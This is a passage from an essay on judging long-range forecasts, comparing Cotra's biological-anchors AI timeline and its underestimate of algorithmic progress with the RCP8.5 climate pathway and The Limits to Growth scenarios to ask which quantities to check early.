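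Kokotajlo told Collier that his record should count for something, "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". *AI 2027* covers fewer years than his 2021 story but more technological change. The 2021 story goes from models that predict text to chatbots, models that reason in text, and then agents. *AI 2027* adds huge groups of cooperating agents, models that keep learning while in use, new architectures and an intelligence explosion. His record is good evidence that he can predict the next steps while AI progresses along familiar lines, which supports the chapters on 2025 and 2026. It gives much less support to the chapters in which AI systems take over the research.

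### Cotra's biological anchors

In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo based the falling cost of training mostly on figures from a report that Ajeya Cotra had written the year before, though he expected costs to fall about 50% faster in the near term. Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s. The two forecasters roughly agreed on several trends, but their forecast dates differed by more than 20 years.

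Cotra's report estimated when AI would become transformative, which *Biological Anchors*, an early review by Alexander, explains as causing a change as great as the Industrial Revolution. She estimated how much computation training such a system would take, using comparisons with biology. One comparison was with the human brain, and another with all the computation in the brains of all animals throughout evolution. She then estimated how fast the available computation was growing, after adjusting for better algorithms. If growth is steady, the calculation is

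years remaining = log(computation needed ÷ computation available) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

This is an endpoint forecast, but its inputs could be checked along the way. *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (Alexander, 2026) checks them against Epoch AI data that John Crox compiled for a review of a related model. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper, but she left out the trend towards longer training runs. Her largest error was on algorithmic progress, which she expected to make training 30% more efficient each year. The actual figure was about 200%, a threefold gain. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the predicted 3.6-fold.

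The formula shows how much each error matters. Alexander puts the gap between the AI of 2020 and AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. The table gives the time needed to close that gap at various growth rates. The 2.8 is Cotra's 3.6 divided by 1.3.

| | Physical compute, growth per year | Algorithms, gain per year | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumptions | 2.8-fold | 1.3-fold | 22 |
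| Only physical compute corrected | 3.6-fold | 1.3-fold | 18 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 2.8-fold | 3-fold | 13 |
| Both corrected | 3.6-fold | 3-fold | 12 |

Correcting the algorithms alone removes nine of the 22 years. These dates are all earlier than Cotra's because her model assumed that spending growth would eventually slow, but the relative importance of the two errors should be similar.

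### Why the estimate of algorithmic progress failed

Cotra relied mainly on a paper by Hernandez and Brown on image-recognition programs. They found that the computation needed to match an early program called AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Cotra thought progress towards transformative AI would be slower, because researchers couldn't work on that goal directly as they could on a well-defined benchmark. Her rate of 30% a year corresponds to the required computation halving about every 32 months, whereas at the actual rate it halved in less than eight.

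The paper's own rate was about 68% a year. Cotra's adjustment therefore accounts for a little under a third of the error on a logarithmic scale, and the choice of paper accounts for the rest. According to Alexander, later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones. Matching AlexNet was an easy task for which researchers had already found most of the improvements, while the most advanced AI still had plenty of room to improve.

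The rate of algorithmic progress is still not simple to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes three estimates with halving times of six to eight months, but they don't all measure the same thing. Epoch's estimate is for the computation needed for training, while Gundlach and colleagues started from prices and removed the effect of cheaper hardware.

Cotra warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist quoted this warning and complained that she had "spent time on the wrong things". Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who had two more years of data, correctly expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra had. He also pointed out that she had used single values for such inputs instead of ranges, which made the model too confident. The model gave less than a 10% chance of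 AGI arriving as early as today's median forecast.

Someone checking the report in 2023 could easily have missed the problem, because the most visible evidence, the new data centres, matched the forecast. Scoring spending, hardware prices and algorithms equally would have given two good results out of three, even though the forecast date was about two decades too late. Cotra let readers change the inputs and see how the date moved, which is a better way to decide which input to watch than counting matches.

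*What 2026 looks like* contains a milder version of the same mistake. In its chapter on 2025, better techniques have made pre-training a large model about ten times as efficient as in 2020. A threefold gain each year would have made it about 240 times as efficient. The story still did well as a forecast because few of its main events depended on that number.

### How far the correction moved the date

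In 2023, Tom Davidson extended Cotra's approach to include AI's own contribution to AI research, which moved the median for AGI from 2053 to 2043. Alexander reports that Crox got 2030 when he put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model, but Crox had also made a new estimate of how much AI research existing systems could already automate. The new growth rates alone moved his date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034, more than half of the total shift.

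Alexander calls Cotra's date for AGI twenty years too late, but AGI has not arrived, so he is comparing her date with other people's forecasts. He also helped to write *AI 2027*, one of the best-known forecasts of an early date. Data support the claim that Cotra got algorithmic progress wrong, but the claim that her endpoint is wrong is still an opinion, though a widely shared one. A corrected version of her model gives 2030, but it can't count as a successful prediction because Crox corrected it after seeing the data.

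Besides the wrong growth rate, Cotra's forecast may have had a wrong starting point, which checking growth rates would not have revealed. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander highlights a serious objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had estimated that the AI of 2020 was about 2.5 orders of magnitude (roughly 300 times) less efficient than the brain. She based this partly on comparisons between other technologies and their natural equivalents, such as dialysis machines and kidneys, or solar panels and leaves. Schneider-Joseph points out that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. Even at Cotra's rate of 30% a year, algorithms become about 190 times as efficient in 20 years, so an estimate that ignores the date could be wrong by almost the size of the whole adjustment.

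### RCP8.5

Climate scientists had a similar argument about which quantity to check. RCP8.5 is an emissions pathway in which greenhouse gases and other human influences trap an extra 8.5 watts of heat per square metre by 2100. For more than a decade it was the highest pathway in common use. In 2020 Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended it because its cumulative carbon dioxide emissions were within 1% of the historical total. They also considered it the best match to the emissions expected up to mid-century under existing and announced policies. Checking cumulative emissions made sense because warming depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide people have emitted.

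Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters replied that the match depended on high figures for land-use emissions, such as those from clearing forests. Fossil fuel emissions were heading well below the RCP8.5 pathway, which reaches its very high emissions later in the century through a huge expansion of coal. A match that depends on forest clearing is weak evidence about whether that expansion will happen.

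A running total also responds slowly when two pathways separate. Suppose emissions start at 40 units a year and either stay there or grow by 2% a year. In the fifteenth year, emissions on the growing pathway are 32% higher, but the total over the fifteen years is only 15% higher. The total may be the right measure for predicting temperature, but yearly emissions give an earlier sign of which pathway the world is following.

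The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Scientists now say this worst-case climate scenario is ‘implausible’* (2026) traces doubts about the coal assumption to a 2017 paper by Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi, who called pathways like RCP8.5 "exceptionally unlikely". In *Nature* in 2020, Hausfather and Peters wrote that the pathway was becoming less plausible every year. In April 2026, six years after Schwalm and colleagues reported a match to within 1%, a group of scientists responsible for evaluating emissions scenarios concluded that the high-end pathway had become implausible, citing cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions.

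President Trump called the change an admission that the projections had been "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!". But scientists designed RCP8.5 to explore what very high emissions would do to the climate. His complaint would be fair if it had been a forecast, but an exploratory pathway needs only to be possible and extreme enough to be informative. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Hausfather, Peters and Piers Forster wrote that such pathways were never meant to show the most likely outcome, even in a world that did nothing about climate change. Hausfather accepts that people too often presented RCP8.5 as "business as usual". The 2026 group also found that many low-emission pathways no longer fitted this decade's trends, so the change did more than move away from alarming scenarios.

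A defender can't fairly treat a pathway as both a mere exploration and a prediction. If RCP8.5 is only an exploration, its close match with past emissions is no reason to call it likely. Anyone who does take the match as a reason to expect RCP8.5 must count a later divergence against it. Likewise, *AI 2027* presented 2027 as roughly the most likely year, so its defenders can't fairly call the story just a planning exercise if events go another way. Critics, however, shouldn't treat it as a median forecast.

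### The Limits to Growth

In *The Limits to Growth* (1972), Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens ran a computer model of population, industry, food, natural resources and pollution under various assumptions. In the "standard run", growth continues into the twenty-first century until resources become scarce, and then industry and population collapse. In other runs, better technology or deliberate limits on growth soften or prevent the collapse.

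In 2008 Graham Turner compared three of these scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000 and found that the standard run matched best. Many readers took this as evidence that the world was on course for collapse. Gaya Herrington repeated the comparison about twelve years later with more recent data and four scenarios. Two scenarios now matched best, ahead of the standard run: a version with more natural resources, which ends in a collapse caused by pollution, and one with rapid technological progress, in which output declines without a collapse.

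Both researchers found close matches, but the best-matching scenario changed between their studies, and Herrington's two best matches end differently. She noted that the differences between the scenarios were often still small and would become much larger after 2020. If two scenarios differ by 4% and the data have a typical error of 5%, a perfect match with one of them favours it by only about 1.4 to one. Thirty years of data could show that the model described growth well, but they gave little evidence about how the growth would end.

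Herrington's result is still some evidence against the one future that the 1972 researchers had hoped for, because the scenario in which people deliberately limit growth matched the data worst. But neither comparison could show that the world was heading for collapse.

### How soon the paths separate

The scenarios in *The Limits to Growth* took almost fifty years to separate clearly, but AI scenarios separate much faster. Cotra's assumed growth in effective compute and the actual growth differ by a factor of 3 after one year and 26 after three years. The steady and accelerating time-horizon curves in the first *AI 2027* timelines model also move far apart between the first and third years. An AI forecaster can therefore learn within a few years that an assumed growth rate is wrong, if someone measures the actual rate.

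However, people have counted population and carbon dioxide emissions in much the same way for decades, while AI benchmarks often become too easy within a few years. METR's time-horizon tasks became too easy just when the curves were moving apart. Faster separation between curves is of little use if the benchmark becomes too easy before anyone can tell them apart.

The time left to act also differs. When scientists began to call RCP8.5 unlikely in 2017, its end date was 83 years away, so governments had time to adjust their plans. In *AI 2027*, only nine months pass between the superhuman coder and superintelligence, so clear evidence for the scenario could come too late for much preparation.

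The older cases suggest which quantities to check before a forecast's outcome is known. Coal use was a better guide than total emissions to how RCP8.5 would hold up, and algorithmic progress was a better guide than spending on data centres to how Cotra's date would hold up. For *AI 2027*, the corresponding quantity is how much AI speeds up AI research.
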